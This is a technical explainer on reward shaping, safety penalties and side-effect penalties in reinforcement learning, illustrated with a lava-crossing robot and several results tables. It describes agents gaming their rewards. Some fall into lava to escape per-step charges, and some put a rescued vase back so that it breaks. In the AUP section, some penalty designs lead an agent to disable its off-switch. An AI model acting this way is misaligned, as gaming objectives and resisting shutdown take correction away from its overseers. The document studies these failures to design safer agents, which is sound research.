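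In the first section's lava example, the robot's short route returns 0.70 and its long route returns 0.49. A bonus of 0.1 for setting out on the long route is not potential-based, because the agent receives it on only one of the two routes. It raises the long route's return to 0.59, so the short route is still better. A bonus of 0.3 would raise it to 0.79 and make the long route better. A designer who doesn't know the returns can't tell whether a bonus like this is small enough to leave the best route unchanged, but a potential-based bonus leaves it unchanged whatever the returns are.

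In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that harmless exceptions like the bonus of 0.1 exist in every non-trivial environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises, for any particular task, every change to the reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The guarantee also holds when the task reward is bad. Potential-based shaping changes the total reward for both of the robot's routes by the same amount, so the trained robot still takes the short route and falls in one episode out of ten. A designer who wants the robot to take the long route has to change the task reward itself, for instance by adding a penalty for falling.

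### Same best policy, more deaths

The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't cover what the agent does while it is still learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set out to measure that behavior. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the lava map and on a similar map with a wall in place of the lava. The gap in the lava or wall moved between episodes. The agents had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. They earned a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, and more if they reached it sooner.

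Only the shaping reward differed between conditions. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated them from the full map, which the agent never saw. The guarantee still applies because the cancellation works for any sequence of states, however the agent chose its actions.

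There were 160 runs of three million steps, ten for each combination of reward, map and view. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of success rate against training time, so it is 1 for an agent that succeeds from the start and 0 for one that never succeeds. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | Shaping reward | Learning score | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
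|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| 7×7 | Shortest path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| 7×7 | Straight line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
| 7×7 | Straight line, lower beside lava | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1 of 10 | 0.563 |
| 7×7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |
| 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 | 0.187 |
| 5×5 | Shortest path | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.430 |
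| 5×5 | Straight line | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 | 0.582 |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, though the result only just reaches statistical significance for the larger view (p = 0.0499) and is clearer for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to the learning score. It leads the agent up to the lava line wherever the agent is, while the shortest-path potential leads it through the gap. With the larger view, 23% of episodes under the straight-line potential timed out without the agent crossing, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential.

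Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a drone study by Zhang and colleagues that found an even wider gap. At 9 metres per second, drones succeeded 43.75% of the time when trained with shortest-path distance and never when trained with straight-line distance. That study did not use the exact potential-based form, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Both potentials came with more early deaths than no shaping at all, and the straight-line one more than doubled them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the rule that terminal states have a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. A step into the lava moves the agent to a terminal state, so its shaping reward is

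$$0.99 \times 0 - (-0.5) = 0.5.$$

The best possible step towards the goal raises the potential from −0.5 to about −0.382, and earns

$$0.99 \times (-0.382) - (-0.5) \approx 0.12.$$

At that moment, dying gives the agent about four times as much reward as making progress. Over the whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total, because an agent that walks on receives the rest over later steps, and it also gets the task reward. But PPO learns from single steps and short sequences of steps, and a nearly random agent seldom reaches the goal and receives the task reward.

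Making the straight-line potential 0.118 lower in cells beside the lava, as a warning, didn't reduce deaths. This may be because, under the formula, lowering a cell's potential from −0.5 to −0.618 raises the reward for stepping from it into the lava from 0.5 to 0.618. The only way through is a gap in the lava row, so the lower potential also discourages the agent from using it.

The agents with the naive bonus died least often, in 7.7% of early episodes, but none of them learned the task on either map. They moved in loops in nearly every test episode. Comparing rewards only by deaths would therefore have led a designer to choose the worst one in the study.

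Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their comparisons of learning scores in advance, but not their comparisons of death rates, so the latter are weaker evidence. Still, the increase in death rate under the straight-line potential is too large to attribute to chance. With the smaller view, it was 39 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 48). Someone training a physical robot would want to count early deaths before choosing a potential.

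### Loops that nobody has explained

On the map with a wall, shaping could improve little, because unshaped agents already scored 0.89 with the larger view and 0.94 with the smaller one. With the smaller view, shaping made results worse. The straight-line potential lowered the score to 0.82. All ten unshaped runs learned, but under the shortest-path potential three of the ten never did, and their agents went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven ended with success rates of 0.94 or more.

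Rewriting the shaping reward suggests a cause:

$$F(s,s') = \left[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right] + (\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed part rewards progress. The second part is positive when the potential is negative, so the agent gets a small reward at every step, even for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. This doesn't affect the discounted total, but the undiscounted total keeps growing with time. In the three failed runs, the agent collected between 2.51 and 2.77 in total when an episode timed out, but only about 2.1 when it reached the goal.

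To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turns the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 before. So the reward for standing still can't be the whole cause. They suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. One is that the critic, which predicts the return, must now account for a potential that depends on the agent's position on the map, which a small view may not reveal. The other is that the software rescaled the rewards during training, and shaping changes that scale.

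The study also found no sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, though the uncertainty was large. It used two small maps and one PPO configuration, which was not tuned for each reward. Its results also can't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of the map knowledge in the potential. Giving the path length directly to the critic would have been one way to separate the two.

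### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant to the potential doesn't change how it ranks states, but it can determine whether an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko showed this with a perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values all started at −1 or at 1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at 0 learned it quickly. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, the first action the agent tries looks better than the rest, and the agent keeps repeating it.

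Their remedy is to shift the potential to suit the starting estimates. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential adds b to every shaping reward except the one on the last step of an episode. The best choice is

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r,$$

where Q_init is the starting estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, r is −1 and the starting estimates are small, so b should be about 1. Of the values that Müller and Kudenko tried, only 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 gave the best policies.

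The method's weak point is the last step of an episode. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, a discount factor of 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the recommended shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so ending an episode far from the goal gives a large positive reward. Müller and Kudenko treated time-outs as terminal, and some of their agents got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. By the same formula, a step into lava would give a much higher reward after the shift than before it. Müller and Kudenko warn that the method is less suitable where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

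An upward shift has the opposite effect. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1, which would change the reward for stepping into lava halfway to the goal from 0.5 to −0.5, but would also reduce the reward for the last step to the goal by 1. They tried this shift only on the map with the wall, so its effect on deaths is unknown.

### Bonuses for novelty

When designers cannot define a useful measure of distance to the goal, they often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This novelty bonus can draw the agent towards danger. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, agents trained with a popular novelty bonus tend to seek out risky behaviour, which researchers have named "dancing with skulls".

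Subtracting all of a novelty bonus at the end of the episode converts it into potential-based form. The subtraction has to offset discounting, so with γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. When Forbes and colleagues tried this method on Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never scored a point.

Their own method drops the requirement that the bonuses add up to the same total for every policy. It estimates the return from the game and the return from bonuses separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy on game points but the bonus would make it look better, the method lowers the bonus just enough to prevent that. If an action looks at least as good on game points but the bonus would make it look worse, the method raises the bonus.

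All the tested versions scored higher than earlier methods that preserve the best policy. The highest-scoring version, which phases the corrections in as the estimates improve, also did better than the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038). The proof assumes accurate estimates and a training algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Both assumptions concern the end of training, so this guarantee, like the one from 1999, doesn't limit how much risk the agent takes early on.

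### Shaping a safety cost

Designers can also shape a cost. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies side by side, one for the task and one that only tries to avoid violating a safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky, the safe policy takes over. The rules can depend on history, such as a requirement to stay put for one more step after entering a certain kind of cell. A small state machine called an automaton tracks how close the agent is to a violation.

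The basic cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which is as uninformative as a reward given only at the goal. Goodall and Belardinelli compared two ways of shaping it on one grid. *Automated shaping* gives higher values to automaton states that are closer to a violation, so moving closer raises the cost. *Cycle-based shaping* uses the number of steps needed to return the automaton to its initial state, so returning quickly lowers the cost.

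In RECREG, automated shaping made learning slightly unstable and the final policy worse, while cycle-based shaping made learning steadier and produced the best final policy. The difference was larger for a baseline that trains a single policy on the task reward minus the cost times a fixed penalty weight. This baseline collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward with automated shaping, but improved on both safety and reward with cycle-based shaping.

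A fixed, bounded potential with the right terminal values would change the weighted cost of every policy by the same amount, so it shouldn't turn a useful agent into an idle one. Either learning went wrong, as it did in the looping runs on the wall map, or the shaping broke one of the theorem's conditions, and the comparison doesn't show which. Oddly, the form that worked better clearly breaks a condition, because it gives violating states an infinite potential. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the difficulty of tuning a penalty weight, since even a subtle change in the cost can upset the balance between the task and safety.

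## How large a penalty for unsafe outcomes must be

A designer who wants the lava robot from the first section to take the long route can subtract a penalty weight P from its reward whenever it falls. This lowers each route's expected reward by P times the chance of falling on that route.

| Choice | Expected return | P = 1 | P = 10 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.70 − 0.10P | **0.60** | −0.30 | −9.30 |
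| Long route | 0.49 − 0.01P | 0.48 | **0.39** | −0.51 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The short route gives the highest return when P is below about 2.33, the long route does when P is between 2.33 and 49, and not moving does when P is above 49. Each switching point is the difference in task return divided by the difference in risk, which gives 0.21/0.09 ≈ 2.33 for the short route against the long route and 0.49/0.01 = 49 for the long route against not moving.

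Reaching the goal is worth 1, so a penalty of 49 makes one fall as bad as 49 arrivals are good. A designer who picks 1,000 as a precaution has decided, perhaps without meaning to, that no crossing is worth the risk.

The switching points also depend on risks that the designer may not know. If the long route's chance of a fall is really 3%, its expected return is 0.47 − 0.03P, and the useful range of penalties shrinks from 2.33–49 to about 3.3–15.7. With a penalty of 20, the robot would then never leave its starting point.

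The range has no upper end if the robot can do the job without risk. Suppose there is also a bridge that takes 15 steps and never fails. Crossing it returns 0.25 whatever P is, so the robot takes the bridge for every P above 24, and no penalty makes stopping better. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) sets out conditions under which a penalised reward gives a policy that is both safe and optimal for the task. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, 2025) reports that penalties can bring an ordinary learning problem arbitrarily close to one with strict safety constraints. Results like these are reassuring when a safe solution exists, but the original lava field has none.

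### Falling to escape the step charge

The lava robot can stop without penalty. Suppose instead that it loses 0.05 at each step until it reaches the goal or falls, and that the safe route takes 30 steps. Taking this route returns 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.50. Stepping into the lava next to the start returns −0.05 − P, where P is the penalty for falling. With P = 0.2, that is −0.25, so the best policy is to fall immediately, despite the penalty. P must exceed 0.45 for the safe route to be better, or 3.95 if that route takes 100 steps.

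A reward for every step survived implicitly penalizes failure, because an agent that fails loses the rewards for later steps. Standard benchmarks with simulated walking robots give such a reward, called an "alive bonus", until the robot falls over. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a fall can lose the agent up to 100 without any explicit penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed the bonus from their test tasks because it builds the safety objective into the task reward.

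### Harm that arrives late

Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if the agent has done no harm yet but every sequence of actions leads to harm, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They assume that the harm follows within some number of steps H, and ask how large the penalty must be for the agent to avoid irrecoverable states too.

In their set-up, nothing happens by chance, the task reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and an agent that reaches an unsafe state receives −p on that step and every later one. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −p forever, which gives a return of at most

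$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - p\,\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to win if the first quantity is below the second, and rearranging gives

$$p > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, p must exceed about 0.106 if harm follows within 10 steps. Since p recurs forever, this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. If harm can take 100 steps to arrive, the single penalty must exceed about 173, because the agent can collect more reward before the harm and discounting shrinks the penalty more.

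Thomas and colleagues used this formula in an algorithm that learns to predict the environment and trains on predicted sequences of ten steps, so it can receive many penalties with fewer real accidents. On four simulated robots, it matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning methods that did not predict the environment, with a fraction of their violations. When they set the penalty by hand instead of using the formula, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

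An appendix sketches an extension to environments with chance, where an action counts as safe if the agent can keep its risk of harm below a threshold, but the extension does not work. Its formula divides by qγᴴ − p, where p now stands for the threshold and q for the least chance that an action over the threshold causes harm within H steps. Under the appendix's definitions, q is at most p, so the divisor is negative and raising the penalty never satisfies the condition. The underlying problem is that a penalty can separate two policies only if there is a gap between their risks, and an action just under a 5% threshold carries almost the same risk as one just over it.

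### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) incorporate that gap into their answer. They define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policy safe for any task reward within a known per-step range, R_min to R_max. A policy is "safe" if it has the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending. They varied the penalty in a small chain of states, and later in a grid with lava, and found that low values led to unsafe policies and high values to slow learning.

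Their analysis uses two properties of the environment:

- The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it.
- The *controllability* C is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending.

An early version of the work gives the reward for an unsafe ending as

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

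The second term is a worst-case version of the division that gave 2.33 and 49. Switching to a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in task return and raises the chance of harm by at least C, so a penalty larger than (R_max − R_min)D/C outweighs the gain.

In the lava field, the reward per step ranges from −0.05 to 0.95, a range of 1, with the highest reward given for the step that reaches the goal. The longest route has 10 steps, and the smallest difference in risk is 0.01, between the long route and stopping. The formula therefore gives a penalty of 1 × 10/0.01 = 1,000. This is about twenty times the 49 that is enough to stop this robot, but other tasks on the same field can need a larger penalty. If every step of the long route gave a reward of 0.95, the robot would take that route unless the penalty were at least about 950.

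### Checking the theorem

The early version claimed that, for any task reward in the range, the optimal policy is safe whenever the reward for unsafe endings is below R̄ and unsafe whenever it is above R̄.

The claim about rewards above R̄ is too strong. Suppose task rewards lie between −1 and 0, and the agent chooses in a single step between a goal with reward 0 and lava with reward −0.5. Both D and C are 1, so R̄ is −1. The lava's reward is above R̄, yet the agent chooses the goal. A weaker, worst-case claim does hold. For any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty, *some* task reward in the range makes the optimal policy unsafe. In this example, a goal reward of −1 does so, because the lava's reward of −0.5 is then higher.

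The other half requires the range of rewards to include zero. If every step has a reward of −1, then R_min and R_max are both −1, the second term is zero and R̄ is −1. A lava reward of −2 is below R̄, as required, but a robot next to the lava gets −2 for stepping in and −10 for walking ten steps to the goal, so it steps in. The proof assumes that a policy's task return can't exceed R_max times D, but when all rewards are negative, the return from a short episode exceeds that bound. Treating the range as −1 to 0 fixes the example, since R̄ is then −10 or lower.

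C must be defined only over pairs of deterministic policies whose risks differ. Two routes that each fail 1% of the time have a risk difference of zero, which would make the penalty infinite. Including random policies would also make it infinite, because one policy can take the risky route only slightly more often than another, making the difference in risk arbitrarily small.

By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had replaced the exact threshold with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. They also proved that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The hardness result is more useful to a designer than the original threshold, because it shows that a designer can't rely on computing the right penalty.

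### Learning the penalty during training

In practice, the agent estimates a penalty from its own predictions of return. During training, it tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, V_min and V_max. When a transition is unsafe, it replaces the reward with V_min − V_max and then learns as usual. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* that this works with any underlying algorithm and adds no new setting for the designer to tune.

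A penalty lowers the value of states near danger, which lowers V_min and raises the next estimate of the penalty. Suppose, for simplicity, that the worst state leads to harm with probability q and earns nothing otherwise. The penalty X then settles at V_max/(1 − q), the solution of X = V_max + qX. That is twice V_max when q is 0.5 and ten times V_max when q is 0.9. If harm is certain from some state (q = 1), X never settles.

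This feedback may explain part of what happened in the lava grid, where the experimenters made the robot slip at random. With no slipping, the learned penalty was fairly small and the robot consistently avoided the lava. As slipping became more likely, the learned penalty grew and the robot took longer, safer paths, although it also fell into the lava more often because it started right beside it.

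The larger test was a Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot steers to a goal among hazards. Normally, the episode continues to 1,000 steps even if the robot touches a hazard. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the rule so that the first hazard ends the episode, as their theory requires. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, with the learned penalty and compared it to plain TRPO and two methods that try to keep safety violations under a limit, here set to zero. The three baselines earned high returns but kept failing at a relatively high rate, often by taking short, risky paths. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often and could still finish the task, though with lower returns.

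Under the original rule, the learned penalty still led to fewer violations than the baselines, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The method's good results therefore depend on the changed rule. The theory doesn't cover a robot that can touch hazards, and so receive the penalty, hundreds of times in one episode.

The method also treats all harms as equally bad. The early paper notes that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby, and suggests multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. With weights below 1, the guarantee would no longer hold for the lesser harms, and choosing the weights requires the judgement that the method was meant to spare the designer.

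### When the penalty stops the agent from learning

A penalty in the right range for a trained agent can still be too large for an untrained one. Suppose that the lava robot at first falls in half of its attempts to cross and reaches the goal in one out of a hundred. With P = 20, an attempt is worth roughly −10, while stopping is worth 0. The robot may learn to stop before it learns the long route, which would have returned 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29. A 2025 conference abstract on Mila's page for Samer Nashed describes the same problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations can leave agents stuck in a poor policy and deter them from exploring. The proposed remedy is to give the agent learned information about how safe its current state is, so that it can be careful only in dangerous places.

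Excessive caution can also be partial. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a standard algorithm with a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks. In one, a simple wheeled vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane. In the other, a quadrotor drone flies a vertical loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. A safe agent therefore cannot avoid some tracking error. The table covers ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

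| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Corrected actions | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

For the vehicle, the high penalty made an almost always unsafe agent safe but roughly doubled its error. The last row is Yun and colleagues' own method, which adjusts each action so that a backup manoeuvre can still bring the machine to safety. It was as safe as the high penalty with half the error, so most of the extra error came from the penalty rather than the lane limit. Unlike a penalty, the method needs an accurate model of how the machine moves.

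For the drone, the high penalty had little visible downside, given how much the runs varied. A large penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, and a few still occurred. The worst was 4 millimetres above the ceiling, compared with 62 centimetres under the low penalty.

### Ordering outcomes by tiers

All of these calculations require some fact about the environment, such as how long harm takes to occur. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by setting a weaker requirement. It sorts states into goals, obstacles and *background* (everything else), and the episode effectively ends when the agent enters a goal or an obstacle. One policy *dominates* another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one count at some point. The paper accepts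 any policy that no other policy dominates.

Ranking the rewards sensibly isn't enough to get one. On a small grid with lava, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards in which lava was worth less than the background and the background less than the goal. In 90.5% of cases the optimal policy was dominated. Their rule is stricter:

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

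The middle term is the return the agent would get by wandering in background states forever. Reaching the goal must be worth more than this, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less. Any reward that satisfies the rule provably makes the optimal policy undominated in every environment with these three kinds of state. The rule also prevents the case where the robot falls to escape step penalties, because wandering forever is now better than falling.

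However, the guarantee does not determine how to trade off risk against performance. In the lava field, none of the three choices dominates another. The short route is quickest, the long route is most likely to eventually reach the goal, and staying put never ends in lava. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 1 and a background reward of −0.05, the middle term is −0.5, so the rule allows any lava reward below −0.5. A robot that stays put now receives the background reward at every step forever. Assuming that any fall happens at the end of the route, the returns are as follows.

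| Lava reward | Short route | Long route | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | **0.38** | 0.02 | −0.50 |
| −20 | −0.89 | **−0.05** | −0.50 |
| −200 | −12.70 | −0.68 | **−0.50** |

All three lava rewards obey the rule, yet one produces a reckless robot, one a careful robot and one an idle robot. Tiers rule out policies that nobody could want, but to choose among the rest, the designer still needs a penalty that reflects how bad a fall is.

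Designers can add tiers for subgoals, such as having picked up a key. With more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues require all rewards to be zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the next better tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. The penalties therefore grow quickly. In a six-tier example with γ = 0.95, the rewards from best to worst are 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and nearly −17,000. The guarantee also becomes slightly weaker, ensuring only that no other policy can reach the worst tier less and every other tier more.

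On three grid tasks with image observations, agents trained with three tiers also learned faster than agents that received a reward of −1 per step until they reached the goal. By the end of training, they also performed better than agents that used the tiers as a potential function. That function's shaping reward is slightly positive for staying within a tier, so it rewards standing still, as in the wall map experiments. But deep learning needs rewards of moderate size, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled theirs to lie between −1 and 0. With many tiers, this put the rewards for the upper ones within a millionth of zero or less, where the learning algorithm could barely distinguish them. On the task with four rooms, learning got steadily worse as the number of tiers rose above five.

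## Side effects the designer did not list

With a penalty of 10 for falling, the lava robot takes the long route, which has an expected return of 0.39. Suppose a vase stands in the way, and walking around it takes two extra steps. Those steps would lower the return by 0.10, and breaking the vase wouldn't lower it at all, so the robot walks into the vase and breaks it. A larger penalty for lava doesn't help, because it lowers the return by the same amount whether or not the vase breaks.

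The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that the task didn't require and the reward didn't cover. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next obstacle may be a lamp or a cat. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed reward for outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under these conditions, the vast majority of possible outcomes are much worse than what people already have, but an agent with suitably limited abilities is still safe and even useful.

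### A penalty for change of any kind

Instead of listing hazards, a designer can penalise the agent for disturbing its surroundings in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from a baseline state s′, a measure d of how far the actual state deviates from it, and a weight β:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

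The penalty's weight has to be low enough to allow changes that the task requires. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. But saving two steps by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the state at the beginning of the episode.
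- *Inaction*: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, but using it penalizes the agent for every change, including changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as damage. Under two of the three measures tested, the agent takes the plate off the belt on its way to the goal to prevent this.

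The inaction baseline fixes this, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it fails when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Suppose the weighted penalty is 2 per step and 15 steps remain after the rescue. The agent can leave the vase off the belt, or put it back and let it break 5 steps after the rescue.

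| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 50 − 15 × 2 = 20 | 50 − 5 × 2 = **40** |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 2 = **48** | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |

Under the inaction baseline, the best policy is to collect the reward and then destroy the vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for rescuing the vase and would penalize it again for undoing the rescue. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent put the vase back with five of eight versions of the penalty under the inaction baseline, and with none under the stepwise baseline.

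The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects unless it is combined with a look ahead. A vase on a moving belt is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, and compare the results. To do this, they gave the agent a perfect model of its environment, which a designer outside a simulator won't have.

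Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the driver of a car does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the baseline, in which the agent does nothing, already includes the crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that the least disruptive action relative to this baseline may be to let go of the wheel.

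### Reachability and attainable utility

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It treats all irreversible actions alike, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states have become harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a deterministic world, it is 1 if the agent is already there, γᵣⁿ if the quickest way takes n steps, and 0 if there is no way. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline and K the number of possible states, the deviation is the average loss over every state y:

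$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(s';y)-R(s;y)\}.$$

This measure is less sensitive to the scale of damage than it looks. With γᵣ = 1 and a room of 100 vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one vase puts half of all the combinations out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking the remaining ninety adds almost nothing to the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which could help but requires somebody to supply the weights. Computing the exact measure also requires comparing every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

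Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best return the agent could get under R_i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The formulas are

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,\qquad \text{SCALE}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

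$$R_{\text{AUP}}=R-\frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}}\,\text{PENALTY},$$

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five stopped an agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that this works because an irreversible loss reduces what the agent can achieve under most goals, including the correct one that the designer failed to write down.

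AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This seems odd until one considers an agent that people are about to switch off. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve *more* under almost any goal than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested this and the choice of baseline in small grid worlds:

| Penalty | Disables the off-switch | Puts the rescued vase back | Blocks a delivery to a person |
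|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise inaction | No | No | No |
| AUP, inaction | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

With the starting-state baseline, whether the agent disables the off-switch depends on the penalty weight λ. The agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues, who tuned the weight for every penalty, found no starting-state version that disabled it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on losses only, so the off-switch objection seems to apply to it.

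In these grid worlds, the agent never finishes the task if the weight λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so a goal worth 1 yields 1 − λ, which is negative.

### SafeLife and the penalty sweep

SafeLife tests side effects in a larger and less predictable world. Wainwright and Eckersley based it on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates on a blue square and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they are fragile, and a careless agent wrecks them on its way. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

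The side-effect score compares where green cells are after the episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Both arrangements are averaged over 1,000 further steps, because a chaotic world has no single outcome to compare against. The distance between them is how much movement it would take to turn one into the other, so a perfect score is zero. Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. In training, they use a cruder penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting value, excluding the goals and the agent's own cell.

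The table gives the results for removing red cells. Performance is the share of possible points earned, and damage is the share of possible damage done.

| λ | Static levels: performance | Green damage | Levels with spawners: performance | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
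| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

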